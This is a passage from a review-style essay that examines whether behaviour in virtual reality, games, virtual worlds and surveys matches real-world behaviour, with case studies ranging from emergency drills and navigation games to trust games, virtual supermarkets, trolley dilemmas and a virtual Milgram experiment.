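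Forty volunteers walked past the screen to find a word on a note behind a pillar, half of them in the real lobby and half in the copy. The researchers did not tell them that the screen was the subject of the study. For half of each group, three actors or three animated characters stood looking at it. Eye trackers gave these average looking times, and afterwards the volunteers tried to describe what was on the screen:

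| | Looking time, nobody at screen | Looking time, audience at screen | Could describe content, nobody at screen | Could describe content, audience at screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lobby | 1.23 s | 1.46 s | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Virtual lobby | 4.61 s | 10.61 s | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

An audience increased the time people spent looking at the screen in both lobbies, by 19 per cent in the real one and 130 per cent in the virtual one. Even the agreement in direction is uncertain, because the difference in the real lobby was only 0.23 seconds between two groups of ten, with standard deviations of about 1.7 seconds. The figures for describing the screen's content are better evidence that an audience had an effect in the real lobby.

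Volunteers in the virtual copy looked for longer but took in less. They moved with a hand controller, which was slower than walking and gave them more time to look, but the headset's resolution made distant text hard to read. An engineer who tested a road sign this way could overestimate how many people would look at it and underestimate how many would understand it.

In a second experiment, Mäkelä and colleagues tested 16 people in both the real lobby and an improved virtual copy, in which they could walk naturally. The volunteers thought they were there to do a quiz on a tablet. The quiz ended after two minutes, and they then waited about five minutes near a screen showing a game they could play by moving their arms. Twelve people noticed the screen in the virtual lobby and ten in the real one. Eight approached or passed it in each. Seven played the game in the virtual lobby and four in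 the real one, for roughly two minutes in both.

Those are close matches, though with 16 people only a large difference would show up. The interviews also revealed that four people in the real lobby had passed the time on their phones. People in a headset couldn't do this, and one man got his phone out before realising that he couldn't see it. A simulation can overstate interest in a screen by leaving out phones, the screen's main competitor for attention, much as the dictator game overstates generosity when it doesn't let players take money.

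### Emergencies

Researchers can't expose people to real fires or attacks, so most comparisons are between a virtual emergency and a physical drill. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* (Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of these. Kinateder and Warren studied how other people influence the decision to start evacuating, and found that the virtual and physical results agreed. Kobes and colleagues studied how smoke affects the choice of exit in a hotel, and found that choices made on a computer screen matched those in the physical drill in some scenarios but not in others. Arias and colleagues compared a physical experiment with two kinds of virtual reality. The time before people began to leave and their choice of exit agreed with the physical experiment when they used a headset, but the results were very different in a room with images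 projected on its walls.

Arias and colleagues also made one of the rare comparisons with a real disaster, the 1980 fire at the MGM Grand hotel in Las Vegas. They put people in a virtual hotel room under similar conditions and compared their actions with a survivor's account. The participants did the same sorts of things as the survivor, but not with the same frequency. One survivor is a very small sample of how people behave in a hotel fire.

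Shipman and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, using a staged version of a knife attack. They told volunteers they could earn £40, or only £5 if they failed, but didn't explain what failing meant. After a few minutes of harmless tasks, a man burst in and shouted that anyone he touched would lose the money. Eighty people went through this in a real sports hall, in groups of 5 to 11. Another 55 did it alone in a virtual copy of the hall, wearing a headset and swinging their arms to move. Software controlled the other characters by replaying movements recorded in the real hall, but the researchers told each headset volunteer that people in nearby rooms were controlling the characters, and most largely believed it.

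Afterwards, both groups filled in questionnaires about their emotions. Anxiety and negative feelings were statistically equivalent in the two settings, meaning the data ruled out any difference that the researchers considered large enough to matter. People who had worn the headset reported more positive feelings, perhaps because virtual reality was still a novelty.

Shipman and colleagues compared movement by modelling whether a person would run or stay still at a given moment. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of moving, so a figure above 1 means people were more likely to move. The headset figures combine the model's estimate for the hall with its adjustment for virtual reality.

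| Factor | Real hall | Headset | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each other person already moving | 1.85 | 2.32 | Yes |
| Each other person already caught | 1.34 | 1.60 | No |
| Attacker heading towards the participant | 1.54 | 0.71 | No |
| Each step up a five-point exercise scale | 1.36 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Being a woman rather than a man | 0.46 | 2.27 | Yes |

Seeing others run made people more likely to run in both settings, and the effect was stronger in the headset, much as an audience had a stronger effect in the virtual lobby. However, the characters in the headset either all tried to flee or all stood still, the two extremes of what had happened in the hall. People who exercised more were readier to run in the hall but not in the headset, which makes sense, since swinging your arms to run takes little fitness.

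The reversal for gender is harder to explain. Women were less likely than men to start moving in the hall but more likely to in the headset. Among people who were already moving, women accelerated more than men in the hall and less in the headset. Shipman and colleagues have no explanation and recommend that others investigate. The reversal may be less certain than its very small p-value implies, because the model used 1,194 snapshots of 135 people, only 18 of whom were women in a headset. Several snapshots of one woman provide less evidence about women in general than the same number of snapshots of different women, and a model has to account for that. If the reversal is real, a planner who used headset data to predict whether men or women would run first in an attack would get the order wrong.

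Shipman and colleagues conclude that virtual reality can accurately mimic the decisions people make in a physical experiment, but their results give reason for more caution. They counted a factor as matching when its effects in the two settings did not differ significantly, and they tested emotions, but not movement, for equivalence. The attacker's direction counts as a match by this standard, although its estimated effects have opposite signs in the two settings and the difference only just missed significance. In a more detailed analysis of speed and acceleration, 27 of 56 comparisons showed no significant difference, and another 23 showed effects only in virtual reality. They attribute some of these effects to cleaner measurements in virtual reality, which is plausible but untested.

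The sports hall drill was also a simulation. Its volunteers could lose £35, but their lives were not at risk, and they may have reacted like the people in the headset because both groups were playing the same unpleasant game. Shipman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far either set of data applies to a real attack. Agreement between the headset and the drill shows that the headset can replace the drill, which is useful because drills are expensive and difficult to organise, but it doesn't show that either can replace field data.

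### Finding the way with a phone game

Sea Hero Quest, a game for phones and tablets, can be useful for studying navigation even though it doesn't look realistic. Players study a map for as long as they like, then steer a cartoon boat through lakes and rivers to a series of numbered buoys from memory. More than four million people have downloaded the game, and its designers hope it could help detect Alzheimer's disease early, since the disease affects navigation.

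In *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding*, Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) tested whether people's performance in the game predicts how well they find their way in a city. Volunteers aged 18 to 30 played several levels, then did a similar task in unfamiliar streets. They had up to a minute to study a map, then had to find a series of doors and gates in the right order without it. The researchers tracked them by GPS and measured how far they walked for each goal they reached.

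The distance people travelled in the game correlated with the distance they walked at 0.46 among 23 people in London and 0.57 among 26 in Paris. These figures exclude a few outliers. Including them would probably have raised the correlations, because some had travelled unusually far in both settings. The relationship was stronger for harder levels, and experience with video games did not account for it. A correlation of about 0.5 leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, and the London figure could plausibly be as low as 0.14. Even so, this is a kind of criterion validity that Groeger and Murphy could not find with a full-sized car.

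This is probably because people had to solve the same problem in the game and on the street, and the researchers scored both by the distance covered. In both, people turned a map into a route, remembered the order of the goals and kept track of where they were. The game has low physical fidelity but fairly high functional fidelity for this task. Groeger and Murphy's drivers sat in a real car, but their simulator scores and the examiner's scores measured different things. The comparison is only suggestive, since navigation may also be a more unified skill than driving.

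The game measured differences between groups less accurately. Men did better than women in both settings, but the gap was 0.89 standard deviations in the game and 0.59 in the streets. The mismatch was much larger for age. *Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults* (Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues, 2025) repeated the London experiment with 20 people aged 54 to 74. On one game level of medium difficulty, 67 per cent of the younger group finished before an arrow appeared to help them, compared with 10 per cent of the older group. On the hardest level the figures were 47 and 5 per cent. In the streets, the two age groups did not differ significantly. On the hardest route, the older group reached 79 per cent of the goals and the younger group 74 per cent.

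The older volunteers were a select group, since all of them could comfortably walk for two hours and had passed a test for cognitive decline. That might explain why they did so well in the streets, but not why they did so badly in the game. Unfamiliar controls may be a cause, although the volunteers' performance on the training level, which needs little more than steering, was unrelated to how well they did in the streets. Being able to carry photographs of the doors they were looking for may also have helped them in the streets.

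The game was also poor at predicting which of the older people would do well in the streets. Only the medium level predicted their performance, with a correlation of 0.41 and a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.75. The correlations for the other three levels were slightly negative. Even if none of the four levels predicts anything, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one will look significant. Goodroe and colleagues recommend adjusting the difficulty to the people being tested, which makes sense, because a level that almost everyone fails can't show who is better at it. But they chose their levels before testing, and the medium one stood out only afterwards. Doctors who want to use the game with older patients need a new study showing that this level predicts how well people find their way in real streets.

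## Do social and economic choices in virtual worlds match surveys and field data?

Driving, walking and finding the way depend on what people can see and how they move. Social and economic choices depend more on who people think they are dealing with and what they stand to lose. For studying how people spend money, a cartoon shop where they spend their own might be more useful than a lifelike shop where they don't.

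Researchers have looked for social and economic choices in virtual worlds, which are online places that many people share, acting through digital figures called avatars, and that continue to exist when users log off. In Second Life, users chat, build things and trade in Linden dollars, which they can exchange for real money. In EverQuest II, they go on quests and trade armour and food. Records of what users do are field data about these two worlds, but may or may not be evidence of how people behave outside them.

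### The mapping principle

The communication researcher Dmitri Williams uses the term "mapping principle" for the idea that behaviour in a virtual world can stand for behaviour outside it only where the two correspond. In Williams's framework, this depends above all on whether people feel the risks and costs as strongly as they would offline, though group size and the design of the virtual world also matter. When a plague broke out among the characters in the online game World of Warcraft, some players spread it for fun because it had no real consequences, so an epidemiologist could not assume that people would act like this in a real epidemic.

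Ducheneaut (2010), in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories*, argues that assuming a direct mapping between virtual and real-world behaviour may be too optimistic in some cases, though perhaps less so than one might think. Where the two differ, researchers should be able to explain why and then allow for the cause. This is hard because they need field data on the same behaviour to notice the difference, and if they find the explanation only afterwards, they still have to show that it works in a new case.

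Others doubt the comparison itself. Lehdonvirta argues that the term "virtual world" leads researchers to treat an online game as if it were a country or a planet, and to design their studies accordingly. Castronova and Falk (2008) argue in *Virtual Worlds as Petri Dishes for the Social and Behavioral Sciences* that the more specific the question, the more closely the setting has to copy real life. A rat maze is a good place to study learning in general, but a study of how American families react to last night's news would need a setting much closer to an American living room.

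### Personal space

Yee, Bailenson and colleagues (2007), in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being Digital*, tested whether Second Life residents follow the same unspoken rules about where to stand and look that people follow in person. For seven weeks, six assistants toured the virtual world and ran a script that recorded where avatars stood, which way they faced and whether their users were typing. This gave 835 pairs of avatars within 3.66 metres of each other, a common limit for social conversation. For each pair, the researchers added up the angles by which each avatar was turned away from the other.

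People tend to look away when they stand uncomfortably close, as in a lift. Avatars also faced each other less directly the closer they stood, but the correlation was only 0.10 in size, so distance accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in where they faced. Pairs in which someone was typing faced each other slightly more, but this relationship was even weaker.

Yee and colleagues also report that pairs of male avatars stood further apart than pairs of female avatars, but their averages of 2.36 and 2.34 metres don't support this. Mixed pairs stood closer, at 2.09 metres. An avatar's gender isn't always its user's. Foster's later survey of 297 residents, reported in *The Second Life of Social Science Research* (2011), found that 23 per cent had at some time given their avatar a different gender from their own.

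Field studies haven't established how personal space differs between men and women, so there is no settled rule for a virtual world to confirm. Of 110 earlier studies that Yee and colleagues cite, only 27 found the expected pattern, with men standing furthest apart and women closest together. The evidence about facing away is better, and it fits with an experiment by Doron Friedman and colleagues, reported in The Psychologist, in which most residents backed away from a computer-controlled avatar that walked up to them. Together these results suggest that some sense of personal space carries over into Second Life, but they give little indication of how strong it is there compared with a real room.

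### The economy of EverQuest II

Edward Castronova, Williams and colleagues asked whether a whole game economy behaves like a national one. Sony, which ran EverQuest II, gave them records of 314 million transactions. According to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*, an account by Williams's university, the game's economy responded as one would expect a real economy to, but with much larger swings. On one server, a separate copy of the game with its own players, prices rose by more than 50 per cent in five months as new players and money poured in. Economists would expect more money to push up prices, but the rise was far larger than is normal in a rich country.

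Williams answered that countries at war and developing countries have had such swings too, so a game might be a precise model of a frontier or black-market economy. This makes the mapping hard to test, because almost any result counts as a match if a game economy can be compared with whichever country is similarly stable or unstable. In a proper test, researchers would name the country before looking at the data.

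One similarity is particularly misleading. The researchers valued production on one server at $130 to $164 per registered user per year, about the same as income per head in Liberia at the time, but the players were not poor. *Virtual economies in videogames used as case studies*, in the International Business Times, puts their average household income at $84,000, compared with $57,000 for the general population. A player who runs out of food in the game can still eat in real life, and Williams's own framework treats this kind of difference in consequences as decisive.

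An experiment avoids some of these problems, because researchers can change one thing in one copy of a virtual world and leave another copy alone. Castronova's group spent $250,000 building Arden, a small virtual world based on Shakespeare, and used it to test the law of demand, that people buy less of something when its price rises. Castronova and Falk report that the law held. This result counts against the idea that players behave arbitrarily because they are in a fantasy. It doesn't show that a virtual world could predict how much less people would buy after a real price rise, which a government planning a tax would need to know.

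### Trust games

Economists measure trust with a game between two strangers. The first player receives some money and can send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to give back. Both do well if the first player sends everything and the second returns a fair share. But a purely selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who expected this would send nothing.

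Fiedler and Haruvy (2009), in *The lab versus the virtual lab and virtual field*, ran the game with students in Munich and with Second Life residents. Every player started with about €2.50 in lab money or Linden dollars. Some of the students just played the game. The others first chatted by text for 15 minutes in small groups in a Second Life room, using avatars the researchers provided. The residents did the same with their own avatars. The table gives the average share of their money that first players sent, and the average share of all their money that second players returned.

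| Group | People | Chat with avatars | Sent | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | No | 50.5% | 34.7% |
| Students | 136 | Yes | 74.5% | 38.2% |
| Second Life residents | 216 | Yes | 59.5% | 29.1% |

The students who didn't chat sent about as much as players in the original version of the game, who sent 53.6 per cent. If Fiedler and Haruvy had compared only these students with the residents, they would have found that residents sent 9 percentage points more, and might have concluded that a virtual world makes people slightly more trusting. In the middle row, students who chatted through avatars sent 24 points more than those who didn't chat. Residents, who also chatted through avatars, sent 15 points less than the students who did, so the 9-point gap was the result of two larger differences partly cancelling out.

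Fifteen minutes of ordinary text chat might have produced the same 24-point difference as chatting in the virtual world, but this was not tested because no students chatted without avatars. The amounts sent did not differ significantly between groups that talked about childhood birthdays and groups that worked out which countries border Zambia.

The 15-point gap comes closer to isolating the effect of who took part, and it grows to about 22 points after allowing for age, gender and the details of the set-up. Older players sent more, and the residents were on average nine years older than the students, so the age difference had masked part of the gap. But the students also sat in a university laboratory with staff nearby, while a resident might have been on another continent. Fiedler and Haruvy suggest that this made the students more reluctant to act selfishly. They add that a few euros is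 a lot compared with wages in Second Life, and higher stakes tend to make people less generous. Separating the effect of the people from that of their surroundings would require testing residents in a laboratory or students at home.

The players also filled in a questionnaire, in which residents reported more trust than students, even though residents gave away less in both roles. On a seven-point scale, residents who played first rated their trust in members of their own chat group at 4.44, compared with 4.07 for students. The difference was not significant for first players, but it was for second players. Within each group, however, first players who reported more trust sent more, by about 5 percentage points per point on the scale among students and 8 among residents. Perhaps people judge how trusting they are against those around them, in which case ratings could be used to rank the members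 of one community but not to compare two communities.

Players also said they trusted people they had chatted with much more than strangers. But when they learned which kind of partner they had, they did not send significantly more to people they had chatted with than to strangers.

### Other games, and an economist's doubts

Chesney, Chuah and Hoffmann (2009), in *Virtual world experimentation*, ran five other economic games with virtual-world residents and found few differences from published results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Residents offered 46 per cent on average, compared with 44 or 45 per cent in earlier studies, which is close to absolute validity. Results in this game vary little among people in industrialised countries.

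Results from the other games matched earlier studies less closely. In the dictator game, where the second player has no say, residents gave away 43 per cent. Students in the earlier studies had given about 25 per cent, but older community-college students and warehouse workers had given 33 to 45 per cent. Chesney and colleagues therefore attributed the residents' generosity to age, but noted that residents sent their decisions to the experimenter in a private message, which may have made them want to look generous. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, residents gave 50 per cent, compared with 33 to 44 per cent in earlier studies. In a coordination game, they chose statistically significantly higher numbers than the students in the closest earlier study.

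Chesney and colleagues had no control group of their own. Published results for the dictator game range from 24 to 45 per cent, so a researcher who chooses the comparison afterwards can find a match for many different outcomes. Most of the games had about 30 decision-makers, so a test could also miss a sizeable difference. Chesney and colleagues call their support for virtual-world experiments tentative, which seems right. Even a perfect match would show only that Second Life can replace a laboratory.

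Duffy is more sceptical, partly because of the 38-cent experiment in Second Life, a trust game in which Duffy, who knew the theory, sent nothing. An economist who has taught the game is not a typical player, but the researchers had no way to screen one out. Unverified identity was also a problem in Foster's survey. At least one resident completed it several times to collect extra payments, and Foster discarded 53 of 350 completed questionnaires as duplicates.

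Duffy thinks the better reason to use a virtual world is to study something that only a virtual world provides, since ordinary online panels also offer cheap access to varied participants. Nicklisch and Salz, for example, paid World of Warcraft players in the game's gold to fish in a virtual lake for half an hour and hand over the catch. The players didn't know they were in an experiment, so they weren't changing their behaviour for a researcher. This is good field data on how generously players repay an employer in the game. Whether real employees would behave the same way again depends on how well the game maps onto real employment. In *Inductive Metanomics*, Atlas warns that the features that make virtual worlds attractive for research, including anonymity, different social norms and low wages, also limit what researchers can learn from them about life outside.

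### Are Second Life residents unusual people?

Researchers might be able to correct for any obvious differences between Second Life residents and other people. Foster compared 189 residents living in the United States with 27,731 adults in a national health survey. The residents were younger (35 years old on average, compared with 48) and fewer of them were men (30 per cent, compared with 44), although Foster had expected Second Life to be mostly male. Income and the proportion of white people did not differ significantly.

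The residents seemed much healthier than people nationally, but most of the difference was due to age. Twelve per cent of residents had ever had high blood pressure, compared with 31 per cent nationally. When Foster restricted the national sample to people aged 23 to 48, the national figure fell to 15 per cent, and most of the other differences in health disappeared. Residents were still less likely to say that they had recently felt sad or nervous, but this may be because the questions differed. Residents ticked a box if they had felt sad, while people in the national survey said how often they had, and Foster counted "a little of the time" as a yes.

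These results are reassuring for health research in Second Life, although nobody knows how well the 189 represent all residents. They are less helpful for the trust game, because a sample can match the population's demographics and still behave differently in the task. When Fiedler and Haruvy allowed for age and gender, the gap between residents and students grew, so whatever made the residents send less was not something a demographic survey measures. People who enjoy an online economy may be keener on profit, as Fiedler and Haruvy suggest, or the room they were sitting in may have affected their choices.

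### Shopping from pictures, in a virtual shop and in a real one

Shopping gives a clearer test, because researchers can record what people put in a real basket. In *Can a virtual supermarket bring realism into the lab?*, van Herpen, van den Broek and colleagues compared a physical shop with a virtual one and with flat pictures of the shelves, which are close to what a survey with photographs would offer. The virtual shop was not especially immersive, since people viewed it on a computer screen and moved around with a keyboard and mouse.

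| | Pictures | Virtual shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk products chosen | 2.58 | 1.53 | 1.19 |
| Money spent on milk | €2.60 | €1.53 | €1.27 |
| Milk and biscuits taken from top shelves | 50.0% | 33.4% | 21.6% |
| Biscuits taken from the left of the shelf | 66.7% | 53.3% | 35.5% |

The virtual shop came closer to real behaviour than the pictures did in every comparison. For milk, its error was less than a quarter as large. It was less accurate on shelf position, which is probably what a shop manager would most want to test, and overestimated the share of purchases from the top shelves by about half.

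On other measures, the virtual shop was no real improvement on the pictures. In both, people bought more biscuits, fruit and vegetables than real shoppers did, and spent more on them. They also chose more national brands and responded more strongly to price promotions. Because both share this bias, a researcher who relied on their agreement would overestimate how well promotions work.

Overbuying probably has more to do with money than with graphics, since shoppers don't have to pay for virtual food or carry it home. *A Virtual Reality Food Court to Study Meal Choices in Youth* cites evidence that giving people a budget brings their purchases in a virtual supermarket closer to reality, although a budget doesn't change how the shop looks. Stronger appetite is a less likely explanation. When van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showed 70 people food in virtual reality and in a matching real set-up,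 the virtual food produced weaker cravings, even when the researchers added its smell.

Taufik, Kunz and Onwezen (2021), in *Changing consumer behaviour in virtual reality*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that virtual reality mostly reproduced real-life findings about consumers. Most of the studies were about food and used students. How encouraging this is depends on what counts as reproducing a finding. Waterlander, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Using a 3D Virtual Supermarket to Measure Food Purchase Behavior*, compared purchases in a virtual supermarket with real ones. The 123 participants, all main household shoppers in New Zealand, visited the virtual supermarket three times in three weeks. According to *Immersive and desktop virtual reality in virtual fashion stores*, the top four food categories were the same in the virtual and the real shopping. This is relative validity for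 broad categories. A virtual shop could pass such a test and still exaggerate the effect of a discount, because people who always buy a lot of bread and fruit will put them in a virtual basket too.

Whether a virtual shop matches a real one can depend on what is measured. In Bressoud's test of a new breakfast cereal with 200 shoppers in France, people's opinions of the product and the brand were comparable in a real and a virtual aisle, but their behaviour differed. Shoppers spent longer in the virtual aisle and paid a different amount of attention to prices, and regular buyers of a brand were more likely to stick to it. Bressoud advised using virtual shops to try out early ideas but not to decide whether to launch a product.

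Most of these comparisons concern averages, but a 2008 experiment by Sharpe and colleagues followed individuals. People chose food and drink during a simulated road trip in an online survey, then ordered in a real McDonald's a week later. *The virtual supermarket* reports that the simulated choices were highly predictive of the real ones. A plain questionnaire might have predicted the orders just as well, because the decision is familiar, the menu is short, and many people order the same thing every time.

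### Moral dilemmas

Nobody can check people's answers to most moral dilemmas against field data. The best-known example involves a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In the switch version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. *Simulating Moral Actions* explains that people tend to approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. Psychologists call sacrificing one person to save more the utilitarian response.

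Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, put people into a moral dilemma in virtual reality and had them act instead of giving a judgement. In two studies with different kinds of people, more of them chose the utilitarian response in virtual reality than in the written version, and their hearts beat faster. The 2025 review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes a later experiment with the footbridge dilemma, in which participants drank a placebo, a little alcohol or a lot. All three groups were more willing to push the man off the bridge in virtual reality than to approve of it on paper. Alcohol had no significant effect on either response, so the two methods gave the same result for alcohol despite the difference in overall willingness to push.

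The gap between virtual and written choices doesn't appear in every dilemma. When Navarrete and colleagues built the switch version of the trolley dilemma in virtual reality, 90 per cent of participants diverted the trolley, which *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes as consistent with written answers. When nearly everyone already gives the same answer in writing, virtual reality can't raise the figure much.

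The written and virtual versions of the footbridge dilemma differ in more than realism. People judge an act in the written version, but in the virtual one they decide whether to carry it out. A person may believe that pushing the man is wrong and do it anyway, in which case both measures are accurate. They may also push him because they know he isn't real and want to see what happens. A faster heartbeat doesn't rule out this second explanation, since people also became distressed in a virtual version of Milgram's experiment while knowing that their victim was computer-generated. Without a record of what people do on real footbridges, we can't tell whether the written or the virtual responses are closer to real behaviour.

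Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, made the stakes seem real by showing participants two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. Participants were told that the five mice would soon receive a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. There was no shock, but the participants didn't know that. Another group only read about the situation and said what they would do.

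In the apparently real version, 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent in the imagined one. The survey correctly identified the majority choice but overstated the share who would refuse to act, at 34 per cent rather than 16. Francis and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in virtual reality, so this result supports their method. The support is modest because Bostyn and colleagues did not include a virtual version, and pressing a button to shock a mouse is very different from pushing a man to his death.

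The participants also answered ordinary trolley problems on paper. Their answers did not predict who would press the button when the mice seemed to be in danger. A single press is a noisy measure, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Still, people shouldn't rely on trolley problems to predict how a particular person will act in an emergency.

### A survey that matched real votes

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested surveys on fairer terms than these comparisons, in which surveys did worst. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Residents received a leaflet describing the applicants, including their country of origin and education, and then voted in secret. The researchers could use the results to estimate how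 much each characteristic helped or harmed an applicant.

They then showed similar descriptions of invented applicants to a sample of Swiss citizens from the same population and asked whom they would accept. Different groups saw the information in different formats. The most accurate format, which listed the characteristics of two applicants side by side, gave estimates that were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the referendums. If coming from a certain country had reduced applicants' support by 20 points in the real votes, a survey with an error of that size would estimate a reduction of between 18 and 22 points.

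The survey and the real votes agreed on the size of effects, which is a stricter standard than most of the virtual shops and games met. This agreement couldn't be checked for individuals, because secret ballots meant nobody could link a person's survey answers to their vote.

The survey probably did well because the real decision closely resembled a survey. Voters had never met most of the applicants and, like the respondents, had only a short written description of them. They voted in private, and a single vote was unlikely to change the outcome, so a voter had little more at stake than a respondent. A virtual polling station would have added a room and a ballot box, neither of which was likely to affect the choice. In a shop, by contrast, a product's position on the shelf affects what people buy, and a written list of products would leave it out.

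Swiss voters accepted or rejected each applicant separately, but the survey came closest to their decisions when respondents did a less realistic task, comparing two applicants at once. The comparison may have made respondents read more carefully, which would help make up for the fact that people usually pay less attention to a survey than to a decision that counts.

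## Does a simulation that feels more real give more valid results?

The Swiss survey's results came closest to the real votes when its task was less like voting. This goes against the common assumption that we can trust a simulation's results more when it seems more real. That assumption combines three claims: better graphics make people feel more present, people who feel present behave naturally, and natural behaviour in a simulation matches field data. Most experiments test only one of these claims.

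### Do better graphics increase presence?

In *Effects of Virtual Reality System Fidelity on Presence*, Belga, McMahan and LaViola (2026) had 50 people chase a butterfly through eight versions of a virtual suburb, spending up to a minute in each. The versions differed in how people moved, how the butterfly behaved, and how the suburb looked and sounded. After each one, people answered ten questions about presence on a seven-point scale. The table gives their average scores.

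| What varied | Less realistic version | More realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Movement: jumping to a chosen spot, or walking | 4.64 | 5.16 |
| Scene: cartoonish and silent, or detailed with background noise | 4.65 | 5.18 |
| Butterfly: often vanishing and reappearing, or always flying | 4.86 | 4.97 |

The detailed suburb raised presence by about half a point, but it also had sound, so its appearance may not account for the whole increase. Walking, which has nothing to do with graphics, raised presence by about the same amount. The butterfly's impossible behaviour made little difference.

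The effects of scene and movement were very large by the usual statistical measure, mainly because most people's ratings shifted in the same direction, not because they shifted far. The researchers had also told people that aspects of the world might change between trials, which may have encouraged them to give different ratings. One person liked how the controllers vibrated to show where the butterfly was, and two heard its wings, although the researchers had programmed neither effect.

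Newman, Gatersleben and colleagues (2022), in *The use of virtual reality in environment experiences*, also found that realism increased presence. They showed each of 120 people one of four virtual places, either natural or built and either more or less realistic. The more realistic places also made people feel more positive and serene. Feelings are the right thing to measure when studying whether a walk in the woods calms people, but this experiment had no real place for comparison, so we can't tell whether a realistic virtual wood would be more or less calming than a real one. In a smaller study of 16 people, Newman and colleagues did include a real lake, and found that the experience of seeing it in virtual reality fell between seeing it in person and seeing it on video.

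Extra detail may also make no measurable difference. For *Perceived realism in virtual reality experiments for human behaviour research* (2025), Arias, Wahlqvist and colleagues built two virtual copies of a lecture hall in Lund. One was nearly photorealistic. The other had simpler lighting and no wood grain, reflections or small objects. Each participant rated either the real hall or one of the copies on 36 adjectives, such as "pleasant" and "open", and the researchers found no significant differences between the three. Only about 30 people rated each copy, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Participants also stood in one spot, where they were unlikely to notice a missing texture. Still, the result gives researchers little reason to add this kind of detail if they only want to study which exit people take.

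### Reacting to something you know is fake

Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, uses two illusions to explain how a crude simulation could still produce natural behaviour. Place illusion, the sense of being there, depends on whether the system responds to the body as the real world does, for example by changing the view when you turn your head or bend down. Plausibility, the sense that the events are really happening, depends on whether they relate directly to you and whether the scenario is credible given what you would expect. *A Separate Reality* treats the two as independent, so a person could feel that they were in a virtual bar without feeling that the argument in front of them was really happening.

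Slater argues that people who have both illusions will respond realistically, even though they know for certain that nothing in the simulation is real. Neither illusion requires photorealistic graphics, and small social cues can help. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes an experiment in which a virtual string quartet seemed more plausible when the players occasionally glanced at the participant.

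Slater had already tested the idea in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006). Participants sat in a small room with images projected on three walls and the floor. They read out word puzzles to a virtual woman, the "learner", and had to give her a stronger electric shock each time she got one wrong. The researchers say that nobody could have mistaken her for a real person, and all the participants knew that she and the shocks were fake.

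For 23 participants the learner stayed in view, and she cried out, demanded to stop and eventually slumped forward. For the other 11, a partition hid her after a brief greeting. Her answers then appeared as text, and she never protested.

| | Learner visible | Learner hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the final shock | 6 of 23 | 0 of 11 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 of 23 | 1 of 11 |
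| Average heart rate, early then late in the session | 74 then 78 | 82 then 79 |
| Median wait when she failed to answer question 28 | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Those who could see the learner also had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, especially during the later shocks. A distressing film might have had similar effects on the body, so the waiting times are stronger evidence. Participants had been told that silence counted as a wrong answer, so they had no reason to wait. But eight of those who could see her repeated question 28, as though she might still answer and avoid the shock. Two participants admitted stressing the correct answers to help her.

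The study is good evidence that people can react strongly to a crude virtual character, but it doesn't show that more realism produces stronger reactions, because it didn't compare a crude learner with a lifelike one. The visible learner also protested while the hidden one didn't, so the protests could account for much of the difference between the two conditions. The number of people who stopped early is also slightly uncertain, because the researchers excluded one person who gave up after five shocks and another who had decided beforehand to leave early.

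The experiment provides even weaker evidence about real obedience. Of the 23 people who could see the learner, 17 (74 per cent) gave every shock, compared with 65 per cent of the 40 people in one of Milgram's conditions. These similar figures may not reflect similar obedience, because Milgram's participants believed they were hurting someone. A person who continues in virtual reality may have reasoned, correctly, that no one is being hurt. One participant said she had to keep reminding herself of this. The virtual learner also protested less violently than Milgram's actor, who shouted, banged on the wall and complained of a heart condition.

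Knowledge of Milgram's work could also have affected the results, since five of the 12 people who wanted to stop knew it well. In a later virtual version, in *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, 16 of the 27 people who knew about the original experiments gave more than 15 shocks, compared with 14 of the 33 who didn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that knowing about Milgram makes people stop sooner.

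Slater and colleagues think virtual reality could be used to study obedience. It seems more promising for comparing conditions than for estimating the overall rate of obedience. Milgram found that people were more likely to refuse when the learner was closer, and in the virtual version more people stopped when they could see the learner. But participants in a virtual study know the learner is fake, and making them believe otherwise would bring back the ethical problem that ended Milgram's line of research.

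### Reactions compared with the real thing

Strong reactions in virtual reality may still differ from reactions in the real world. In *The reality of virtual reality*, Schöne, Kisker and colleagues (2023) point out that presence questionnaires can compare virtual environments with each other but can't show how close any of them is to reality. They therefore compared virtual reality with a real experience, a ride to a height of 33 metres in the basket of a fire truck.

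Twenty-five people took the real ride, 24 watched a three-dimensional video of it in a headset, and 25 watched the same video on a large flat screen. Both video groups stood in a replica of the basket, with an unsteady floor and artificial wind, so the headset was the main difference between them. Heart-rate variability and the brain rhythms linked to alertness and anxiety were nearly the same in the headset group as in the real-ride group, but different in the screen group. A rhythm linked to touch and movement differed among all three groups.

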